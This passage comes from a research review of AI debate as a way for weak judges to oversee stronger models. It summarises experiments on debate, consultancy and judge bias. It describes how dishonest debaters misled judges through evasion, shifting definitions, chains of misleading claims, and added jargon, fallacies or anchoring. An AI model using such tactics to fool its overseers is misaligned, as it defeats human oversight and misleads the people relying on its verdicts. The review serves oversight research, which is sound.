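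Ranking matters more than scoring if the judge only has to pick a winner, so these results support the original debate proposal's idea of training a model to predict human verdicts. But the raters judged whether a speech was good, not whether its conclusion was true. They also heard only one side, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model follows a rebuttal.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write speeches on the same topics. Five of the best model judges, from several developers, rated its speeches above those of the human experts. These ratings alone do not prove that GPT-4.1 argued better, because model judges can be biased towards text like their own. But they are consistent with the 2026 finding that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did.

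### What balanced motions leave out

Tournament organisers look for motions with reasonable arguments on both sides. A variant of the additive model, applied to winning instead of belief, can show what this leaves out:

log-odds that side A wins = m + k_A − k_B

Here m is the advantage A gets from having the better case, and k_A and k_B are the two sides' skill. Organisers try to keep m close to zero, so that results over many rounds depend on skill. AI developers want results to depend on m instead. Two copies of the same system have roughly equal skill, so m determines the result, and the developers hope that it favours the side arguing for the truth.

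Good debaters win from either side, but this shows only that skill can decide debates on balanced motions, not that it beats truth. If being right adds 1.0 to the log-odds of winning, an honest debater beats an equally skilled opponent 73% of the time, but wins only 38% of the time against an opponent whose greater skill adds 1.5. Tournament results can't show whether being right adds 1.0, has no effect, or hurts because the truth is harder to explain. Even on the Taiwan motion, where one side had a clear advantage, nobody can check which side was right. Measuring the effect of being right requires debates about questions with known answers.

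Debating can still expose weak arguments, since it tests them harder than a speech that nobody answers. Opponents can interrupt to point out a gap, and WUDC's judges consider how well an argument held up against the replies and give a team less credit if it contradicts itself.

Schwardmann and colleagues found some evidence that listening to both sides can also bring people's views closer together. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the motion rated the facts that supported it 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. Afterwards the gap was 1.4 points. These estimates are imprecise, and closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Many of these people had just argued against their own politics, so the debate gave them less reason to defend their original views. A judge has no side to defend either, so a debate may affect a judge's beliefs more as it affected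 these debaters' political views than as it affected their views about the side they were assigned.

Tournaments may underestimate how well debate can expose false claims. With 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, a debater who hears an invented statistic can only say that it sounds wrong. An AI debater could find the source and quote it, as the cautious adviser did with the ibuprofen packet. The world championships also ban props, so a speaker there could not hold up the packet.

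## What misleads human judges of AI debates?

Researchers who study AI debate can choose questions with known answers, so unlike tournament organisers, they can count how often the judge picks the wrong side. In the earliest experiments, people played the role of the AI debaters, and the errors researchers recorded had more to do with confusion and missing evidence than with the biases psychologists study. Liu and colleagues later deliberately added such biases to debates.

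### Physics questions at OpenAI

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates much like those Irving and Askell had proposed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates about short but tricky physics problems, in which one person defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

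The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It published no accuracy figures but reports that free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem.

Dishonest debaters often won by being evasive. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added an unrelated question. Judges struggled to remember which objections were still unanswered. Other dishonest debaters took control of how the problem was broken down, then made a series of claims that were each true but pointed to the wrong conclusion.

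Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, its displacement doesn't increase. If it means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The debater switched to whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. An honest opponent could explain the switch, but not easily within 250 characters to someone new to the physics.

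Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each round focused on one disputed claim, and a debater could question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the rest of the debate, so a shifting definition would produce contradictory answers. With human debaters, the team had to approximate the copies. The rules seemed to help with ambiguity, but the team then ran into the arguments described earlier, which are too large for anyone to find the flaw in them.

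*Debate update* describes how to build misleading arguments. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They use the claim to support their answer, then defend it in the same way with a further claim. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. As far as the team could tell, this worked for every physics question it was studying. In long honest arguments, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about one small step to side with the honest debater.

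All of these tactics would give trouble to even an impartial judge who had ten minutes and knew no physics. The team dropped an early plan to compare judges' verdicts with their answers before the debate, so its report can't show whether the debates left judges worse off than no debate would have.

### Arguments that added nothing

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, ran a simpler experiment with more judges. Freelance writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for a right or a wrong answer to a question about the plot, adding short quotations as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question. They could always look at the story, and in some conditions they also saw the quotations, with or without the arguments.

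The quotations made people more accurate, but the arguments did not, and people did best with the quotations alone. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they had distrusted the arguments.

The arguments might have failed because they did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose the best 16 of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgment, and let them decline to answer. The final judgments were:

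| Judges had reason to answer if | Shown with the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 60% sure | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| at least 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| at least 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| at least 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference. Under the looser rule, judges who had read them were somewhat more likely to be confident but wrong. Poor writing does not seem to be the reason, because reviewers gave a sample of the arguments more than 7 out of 10 on average and rated those for the right answer higher.

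These results are less discouraging than the titles suggest. Judges in the comparison group could search the story and saw the passages that the two sides had picked out, so they already had much of what a debate provides. The experiments therefore tested whether arguments help someone who already has the evidence, and the arguments did not help these judges.

### Gains from a hidden text

Julian Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* but kept the story from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotations that the software verified as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

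The researchers then went through the mistaken verdicts, about 24 in debates and 25 in consultancies, and gave each one or more causes. The most relevant were:

| Cause of the error | Share of debate errors | Share of consultancy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
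| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

These figures are shares of the errors, and debates had proportionally fewer errors than consultancies. Missing evidence from a dishonest consultant contributed to a wrong verdict in about 14% of all consultancies, which alone is more than the 10-point gap in accuracy between consultancy and debate. False intuitions contributed to wrong verdicts in about 6% of consultancies and 5% of debates, and rhetoric in about 2% of consultancies and 1% of debates.

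Debate therefore seems to have helped mainly by supplying evidence that a lone adviser would have withheld. It made little difference to how often judges followed a mistaken hunch. But the numbers are small, and some errors had several causes. The researchers could also label only the causes they could see. A judge who believes a claim because it reads smoothly will rarely realize that this is why, and in a transcript may look like someone who missed the other side's argument.

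Judges' existing biases also had little chance to affect the results. The stories were fictional and unfamiliar, so judges started 91% of the debates with an estimate between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test debate on judges with strong opinions.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The model supplied fewer useful quotations and was worse at deception. Judges saw through dishonest AI consultants 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human ones. Because the AI consultants misled judges less often, an opposing debater had less to correct.

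Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Some of the remaining errors were on questions whose answers were hard to establish with short quotations.

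The rules in this experiment prevented some ways of exploiting a judge. Both debaters had the same word limit, so neither could win by writing more. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked whether it was genuine, and judges were told to trust only the genuine ones.

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. They had one model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model, which had not read the story, choose the one most likely to win. When the judges were language models, this raised their accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. The debater with the right answer gained more from being more persuasive than the debater with the wrong one.

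This is the early finding most favourable to debate, because selecting arguments for persuasiveness favoured the true answer when an opponent was present. However, the honest debater could quote a source that the judge trusted. In the OpenAI debates, a debater who understood floating ice had no such source, and evasive opponents often won.

Debate may help only when the judge can't see the evidence, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could explain their results. Michael's debaters had more practice than Parrish's freelancers, and Michael's judges could ask questions. Michael and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy and never tested quotations without arguments, the condition in which Parrish's judges did best. Michael's judges might have done as well with the two sides' quotations alone.

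In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael notes that debate's gains for human judges came from a single kind of task. He adds that Google DeepMind found no benefit on tasks without a hidden text, though its judges were language models. Human judges may differ, since Carro and colleagues later found that debate made people more accurate even without a hidden text.

### Adding tricks to one side

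Liu and colleagues took a more direct approach and changed how one side argued. Both debaters worked from the same four detective stories, including one about a missing quarterback and one about a stolen diamond necklace. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had found most suspicious. Each side gave three speeches, all written by language models: a retelling of the facts, an accusation and then a rebuttal.

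Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, making 68 debates altogether. In an altered debate, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- For anchoring, the debater kept returning to one fact from the opening and treated it as the standard for judging everything else.
- For fallacies, the debater relied on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as drawing a broad conclusion about someone's character from a single outburst.
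- For jargon, the debater described ordinary facts in legal or technical language, so that a small discrepancy might become a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- For verbosity, the debater gave a longer speech with an additional supporting reason.

After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by identifying the side that accused the real culprit. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker's side had the alteration, and 49.7% when the second speaker's did. The average shift towards the altered side was 8.6 percentage points (half the difference), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In an otherwise even contest, a shift of this size would mean the altered side wins about 59% of the time.

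The separate estimates are much less certain, because only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each alteration:

| Alteration | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

None of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, and there was no sign that they differed from one another. The experiment is evidence that such tricks work as a group, but not that any one works better than the others. The estimated effect of jargon was also far smaller than when the distinguished expert used it in the PCB trial, but the detective debaters had no credentials for jargon to reinforce.

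Judges identified the real culprit in about 51% of plain debates and 52% of altered ones, so the tricks changed many verdicts but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Because there were only two possible answers, the judges did no better than chance even when neither side used a trick. Each debater had received the same number of reasons and could not bring new evidence into the rebuttal, which may have removed most of the advantage that the debater defending the correct answer would normally have.

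Judges' confidence was not a sign of accuracy either. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, whereas Michael's judges were right in 88% of the debates where they were at least 95% sure. Neither knowing about a bias nor having experience judging debates protected people from it.

### Who spoke first, and who noticed

The order of speeches seemed to matter more than any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Judges therefore favored the first speaker, the opposite of the recency effect that Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts for complex cases.

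But the researchers did not vary the order within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, and always second in the other two, about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. Any difference between the two orders could therefore come from the stories themselves, since the second pair might have been harder.

Votes from the puzzle website, which Liu and colleagues used to choose the innocent suspects, give a rough measure of the stories' difficulty. Of the "guilty" votes for the two suspects in each debate, the real culprit received 68% in the first pair of stories and 72% in the second. The original stories were therefore about equally difficult, which makes a real advantage for the first speaker more likely. That advantage is still not certain, because the debaters used only some of the clues and may have made a better case in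 some stories than in others. Running each debate in both orders would settle whether it exists.

After giving their verdicts, people said which side had seemed more biased. The 30% who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges may discount an argument when they recognise a trick. But because the question came after the verdict, people may also have been more likely to call a side biased if they had just rejected it.

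People were also poor at telling altered debates from plain ones. They reported some bias in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the plain ones. Those who named the altered side were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% right compared with 51% of the others. Spotting the altered side didn't show whether its conclusion was true, because that side was telling the truth half the time. Distrusting it for its style therefore helped in some cases and hurt in others.

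Among the many participants who explained their verdicts in writing, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, in which marks in the bedroom carpet implicated a guest in pointed heels, while an innocent colonel had suspiciously large pockets. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence got the answer right, compared with 4 of the 16 others. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than those who didn't. The advice to look for physical evidence may therefore suit some cases better than others. Even the judges who followed it sided with the altered debater 69% of the time.

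### Could the other side have exposed the tricks?

The researchers selected the altered debates for their effect on language models. Six models judged each debate before any person saw it, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they had it rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect.

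That selection makes the result less useful for estimating the effect of everyday rhetoric, but arguably more useful for judging the risks of AI debate. A debater in training would also keep whatever won, but over many more attempts and possibly based on human verdicts, whereas other models only lightly screened the detective debates.

The verbosity result may not reflect bias. The longer speeches contained an extra reason with its own facts, so a judge who moved towards the side with more evidence may have been reasoning well. The other three estimates average 7.8 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on verbosity alone.

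The plain debates also fit poorly with the statistical model's assumption that a trick helps both speakers equally. The first speaker won 70.8% of them, but the model predicts only 61.0%. Altering the first speaker's case did not raise that share, which was then 66.9%, while altering the second speaker's case raised the second speaker's share from 29.2% to 50.3%. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so chance could explain some of the mismatch. If the pattern is real, the tricks mostly helped a second speaker catch up.

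A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not react. When one side switched to jargon or a fallacy, the other side's speeches stayed exactly as they were in the plain debate. In an actual debate, the opponent would gain by translating the jargon into ordinary words or objecting that a single outburst proves very little.

Advocates of debate rely on the opponent to counter manipulation. After the talk on *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asked Michael whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation. He replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point it out, and that judges could also enforce rules about arguing in good faith. Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's words fixed to isolate the effect of each alteration. This was a sensible way to measure how susceptible judges are, but it left out the main protection that debate is supposed to offer,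 an opponent who can point out manipulation.

The experiment does show that a competent opposing case is not enough by itself to cancel these tricks. Judges read a full argument for the other suspect and still moved towards the altered side. This result is much weaker evidence about an opponent who names the trick. Such an opponent might also fail, because explaining a fallacy takes up space and the judge may not follow the explanation, as the honest debaters at OpenAI found with ambiguity.

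The experiment also didn't include consultancy, so it can't show whether debate makes judges more or less vulnerable. If the same altered speeches would shift verdicts by 20 points when given by a lone adviser, then debate removed more than half of the effect. If they would shift verdicts by only 4 points, debate made the problem worse. The title's claim that cognitive biases "compromise" debate fits either case, but a developer choosing between debate and consultancy needs to know which is true. Researchers could find out by using the same stories and showing one group of judges the altered speeches alone, and another group a debate in which the opponent had read those speeches before replying.

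## Can debate correct a judge who starts with a wrong belief?

Most judges in the science-fiction experiments started the debate without an opinion, unlike a patient who has always thought ibuprofen is harmless. Two teams tested debate on judges more like this patient, and recorded the judges' beliefs before the debate began.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In each session, a judge said whether a claim was true, exchanged three rounds of messages with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again.

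Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. In the paper's first version, human judges saw only claims about COVID-19. The published version adds claims about climate change and reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so debate presumably helped less on climate.

For COVID-19, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points (not statistically significant) among sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

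The reported percentages also imply how often judges changed their answers in each direction:

| Judges | Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 49% | 25% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of judges' mistakes than consultancy did. Its advantage was that judges who started with the right answer usually kept it. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, while sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time. Perhaps people who doubt official advice on COVID-19 are also slower to trust an AI that sounds authoritative.

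Across both groups, debate corrected 45% of wrong answers and overturned only 15% of right ones, so it passes the test proposed at the start.

The experiment is a weaker test of stubborn beliefs than it seems. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly and mainstream judges 64.2%, so a sceptical outlook made little difference to accuracy on specific claims. A mainstream judge who believes masks work, for example, can still be wrong about how well a homemade one works.

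Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate, though not enough to make it very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who gave every debate verdict a 70% chance of being right would score 0.21.

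### Mistaken beliefs about technology

Carro and colleagues chose questions on which a wrong general belief would mislead people more. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. For example, they first asked people whether supersonic aircraft had ever been developed. They then asked a more specific question: whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only funded research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks nobody has built a supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the second answer, which is false.

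The 507 judges, recruited online, were not experts in these subjects. Each judge either read one debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant. In the debates, each side made three statements of up to 100 words. Every debater had to argue in line with the general belief behind its answer, so the debater defending the false statement about supersonic flights had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft did not exist.

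Among the 92 judges in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet consultancy raised judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

Judges' confidence better predicted whether they were right after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled the main group with judges who read a debate before discussing it, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 75.0% of those who were at least 85% confident. Confidence had not predicted accuracy this way in the detective-story experiment. Judges who started out unsure seemed to gain 4 or 5 points more from debate than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

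### How large was the gain?

The rise of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate, because this group started unusually low. Judges choosing between two statements at random would be right half the time, and the other four groups started at 50% to 52%. If some judges in the main group guessed wrong by chance the first time, guessing again would have raised the average without any help from the debaters. The final score of 57.6% (53 of 92 judges) is not clearly better than chance.

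A steadier estimate comes from adding the judges in two further groups, who read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Among all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance. The judges' general beliefs made a large difference to where they ended up:

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
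|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 181 | 65% | 70% | 38% | 12% |
| Mistaken | 143 | 28% | 44% | 33% | 28% |

Judges who started with a mistaken general belief gained 16 points, against 6 for the others, mainly because they had more wrong answers to change. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group. But of the 40 judges with a mistaken belief who had first picked the right specific answer, 11 abandoned it after the debate. If a random 31% of all the judges with a mistaken belief had switched answers, the group would have gained about 14 points, nearly as much as it did.

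The comparison rests on small numbers. Seven of those 11 losses came from one of the three groups. In the other two, debate corrected 34% of the mistaken judges' wrong answers and overturned 17% of their right ones, which looks more like learning. In the main debate group, the mistaken judges' accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but there were only 45 of them and the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

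The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it sounds, because a significant gain in one group and no gain in the other does not show that the groups differ. The final scores in the main comparison were 9 points apart, and a direct test of that difference gives a p-value above 0.2. When all 324 debate readers are included, the gap is 10 points and the p-value is a little above 0.1.

Still, Rahman and colleagues found an advantage of the same size for COVID-19, with far more judgments, and so did the two successful experiments with hidden texts. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern of changes. Judges in consultancy corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers, at least as large a share as in debate, but they also abandoned 18 of 41 right ones. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore probably real, and in both experiments it came from judges keeping more of their correct answers.

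Also, no subject expert checked the statements, so some judges may have been marked wrong for good reasoning. In one debate, the debater with the supposedly true answer says that the 1973 ban constrained a functioning market, but also that the Concorde, a British-French airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A careful judge might well object that a ban cannot constrain a market three years before it exists. Another of the "true" beliefs is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a well-informed person could reject, depending on what counts as an organ.

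### Does the correction carry over to other questions?

If a debate about the 1970s ban persuades a judge that supersonic airliners existed, she should also do better on other questions about them. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 judges, who read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic, such as whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or only a test flight.

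These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the question they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the transfer could be complete or largely absent. The judges' score was also not significantly above 50%.

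The accuracy of judges with a mistaken general belief rose from 31% on the first question to 48% on the second, while the other judges stayed at a little over 70%. We would expect this if some of the mistaken judges had changed their general belief. But the second question may have been easier for them, and no group answered it without reading a debate first.

### Do panels of judges do better?

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues also grouped the verdicts of people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method they tried with people. Both gains were significant, but after the debate the two voting methods differed by two groups out of 72.

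Even with weighted votes, only 44% of groups reached the right answer when most of their members held the mistaken general belief, compared with 86% when most held the correct belief.

Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another part of the experiment, small groups of judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a third arrangement, one person talked with two language models that argued opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

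Unlike the groups that solved Wason's card puzzle, these judges could rarely prove an answer to each other. For example, a member who remembered reading about the Concorde could only tell the others what they remembered.

### Model judges and the beliefs they are given

Language models already know most of the answers to such questions, so Carro and colleagues had to give them wrong beliefs. They did this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It told the model to answer from the perspective of someone who held a particular general belief, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Each model judged the debates once with the true belief and once with the false one:

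| Model judge | Accuracy with true belief | Accuracy with false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given. The effect was clearest in GPT-5.2. When given a false belief, it chose the right statement in 33 of 198 cases before the debates. Afterwards, it had abandoned 28 of those correct answers and corrected only 6 of its 165 mistakes. For Claude, neither change in the table was significant on its own, but judges given true and false beliefs also moved apart in all seven panel experiments, most of which used only copies of Claude.

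This effect doesn't show up in Claude's overall accuracy with induced beliefs, which barely changed, from 52% to 51%, because its gains with true beliefs cancelled its losses with false ones.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it started with a false belief, and fell from 92% to 75% when it started with a true one. A likely explanation is that a lone consultant who disagrees with the judge meets no opposition, whereas a debate always includes an able advocate for what the judge already believes. In a debate, the judge can adopt that advocate's reasons and dismiss the other side's, much as people do in biased assimilation.

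Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may find it hard to reconcile instructions to maintain a perspective and to revise it. GPT-5.2 might instead have been playing a stubborn character, and doing so more convincingly once the debate had given it arguments to use. The result would still matter to anyone who gives model judges a persona, but it would be weaker evidence about models that are sincerely mistaken.

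Without an induced belief, the models started at 85% or more, and debate significantly changed only GPT-5.2's score, which rose from 85% to 90%. Claude's score fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was just short of statistical significance. Three small open-source models all did worse after debate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72% to 48%.

Personas had a better effect in the COVID-19 experiment. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. After debates in which the debaters knew the persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona and 70.1% for people. The technology study's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. That is too general even for the study's own results, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o partly corrected theirs.

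Panels of three identical Claude judges gained little from voting, and requiring them to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Among outnumbered judges, 26% of those whose induced belief was true gave in to the majority, compared with 18% of those whose belief was false. In panels that mixed models and personas, judges with true beliefs gave in less often (19%) than those with false beliefs (26%). Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%.

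Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical judges could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But they note that the false beliefs may have taken hold more firmly, in which case the result is weak evidence about lying.

### When the judge already trusts the AI

Recchia and colleagues studied judges who start with a different belief, that the AI is usually right.

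In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, while chatting with an early version of GPT-3.5. Half also saw a one-turn debate, with one model-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also saw the debates were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

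The debates may have helped a little, but 4 points is a small difference for groups of this size. The debaters also never answered each other, so this was a limited test of debate.

In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew the model was right most of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the model was again right 75% of the time.

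People became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote about an incorrect legal answer, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but ignorance explains part of it. Someone who cannot recognise the rule that makes an answer wrong can read the relevant page and still feel reassured. On items the model got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People's research was still of some use, since they moved less strongly towards the model's answer when it was wrong. The experiment had no opposing debater, so nobody pointed them to the rule they had missed.

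The findings raise a problem for the other two experiments, in which the consultant was right only about half the time. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If judges kept responding this way, a consultant that was right 70% of the time would bring them to 70% accuracy, the same as they reached through debate, and a more accurate consultant would beat debate, at least on average.

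Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than consultancy in which a leading model chose its own answer and defended it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, with models as judges, debate did better than this kind of consultancy in three of five model pairings on programming and logic tasks.

However, average accuracy can hide whether people catch an adviser's errors, which is what matters most in oversight. A patient who always defers to an adviser with a 90% success rate does well overall but catches none of its errors. Recchia and colleagues found signs of deference in data from a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people tended to do best when they questioned the model least.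 They may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest, in which case they wouldn't catch the model's errors about things they didn't know.

### Did beliefs change, or did people learn something?

Human judges' gains seem to come more from learning new facts than from correcting a bias. Carro and colleagues chose topics that people were unlikely to know about, and their judges started with an average confidence of about 58. Someone may say that supersonic airliners don't exist only because she has never heard of the Concorde, so telling her about it supplies a missing fact. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, and less when it has to revise an existing belief.

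The COVID-19 results suggest the same thing. Debate corrected a smaller share of the judges who started out wrong the more confident they were, from 62% of those with low confidence to 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the high-confidence group, but the difference from debate was not significant. The decline with confidence does not show that anyone reasoned badly, because a confident person should need more evidence to change her mind.

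Debate corrected between a third and a half of judges' wrong answers and led them to give up about 15% of their right ones. More than half of the people who began with a false belief about a technology still chose the false statement after reading the case against it. Both teams asked for the final answer straight after the debate, so some judges who changed their minds may later have changed back.

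## What errors do language models make as debate judges?

Researchers often use language models in place of human judges because the models' verdicts are quick and cheap to collect. For their technology debates, Carro and colleagues gathered 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Researchers also have weak models judge stronger ones to simulate a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do.

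A weak model is a useful stand-in for a human judge only if it makes roughly the mistakes a person would. Models don't make mistakes out of boredom, as people do, but they are trained on much of the same text as the debaters and may share their misconceptions.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the best-known early experiments of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy, but when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate seldom beat asking the judge the question directly. Such a judge may already have most of the information the debaters can provide. Its verdict may also depend on something other than the arguments, and tests of models grading ordinary chatbot answers suggest several possible influences.

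### Order, length and formatting

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. On average, the models kept their verdict 64.8% of the time when the order changed. In 15.0% of cases, they picked whichever answer was shown first both times, and in 4.2%, whichever was shown second. Consistency varied widely, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, keeping 31.1% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 keeping 87.4%. GPT-5 slightly favoured the answer shown second.

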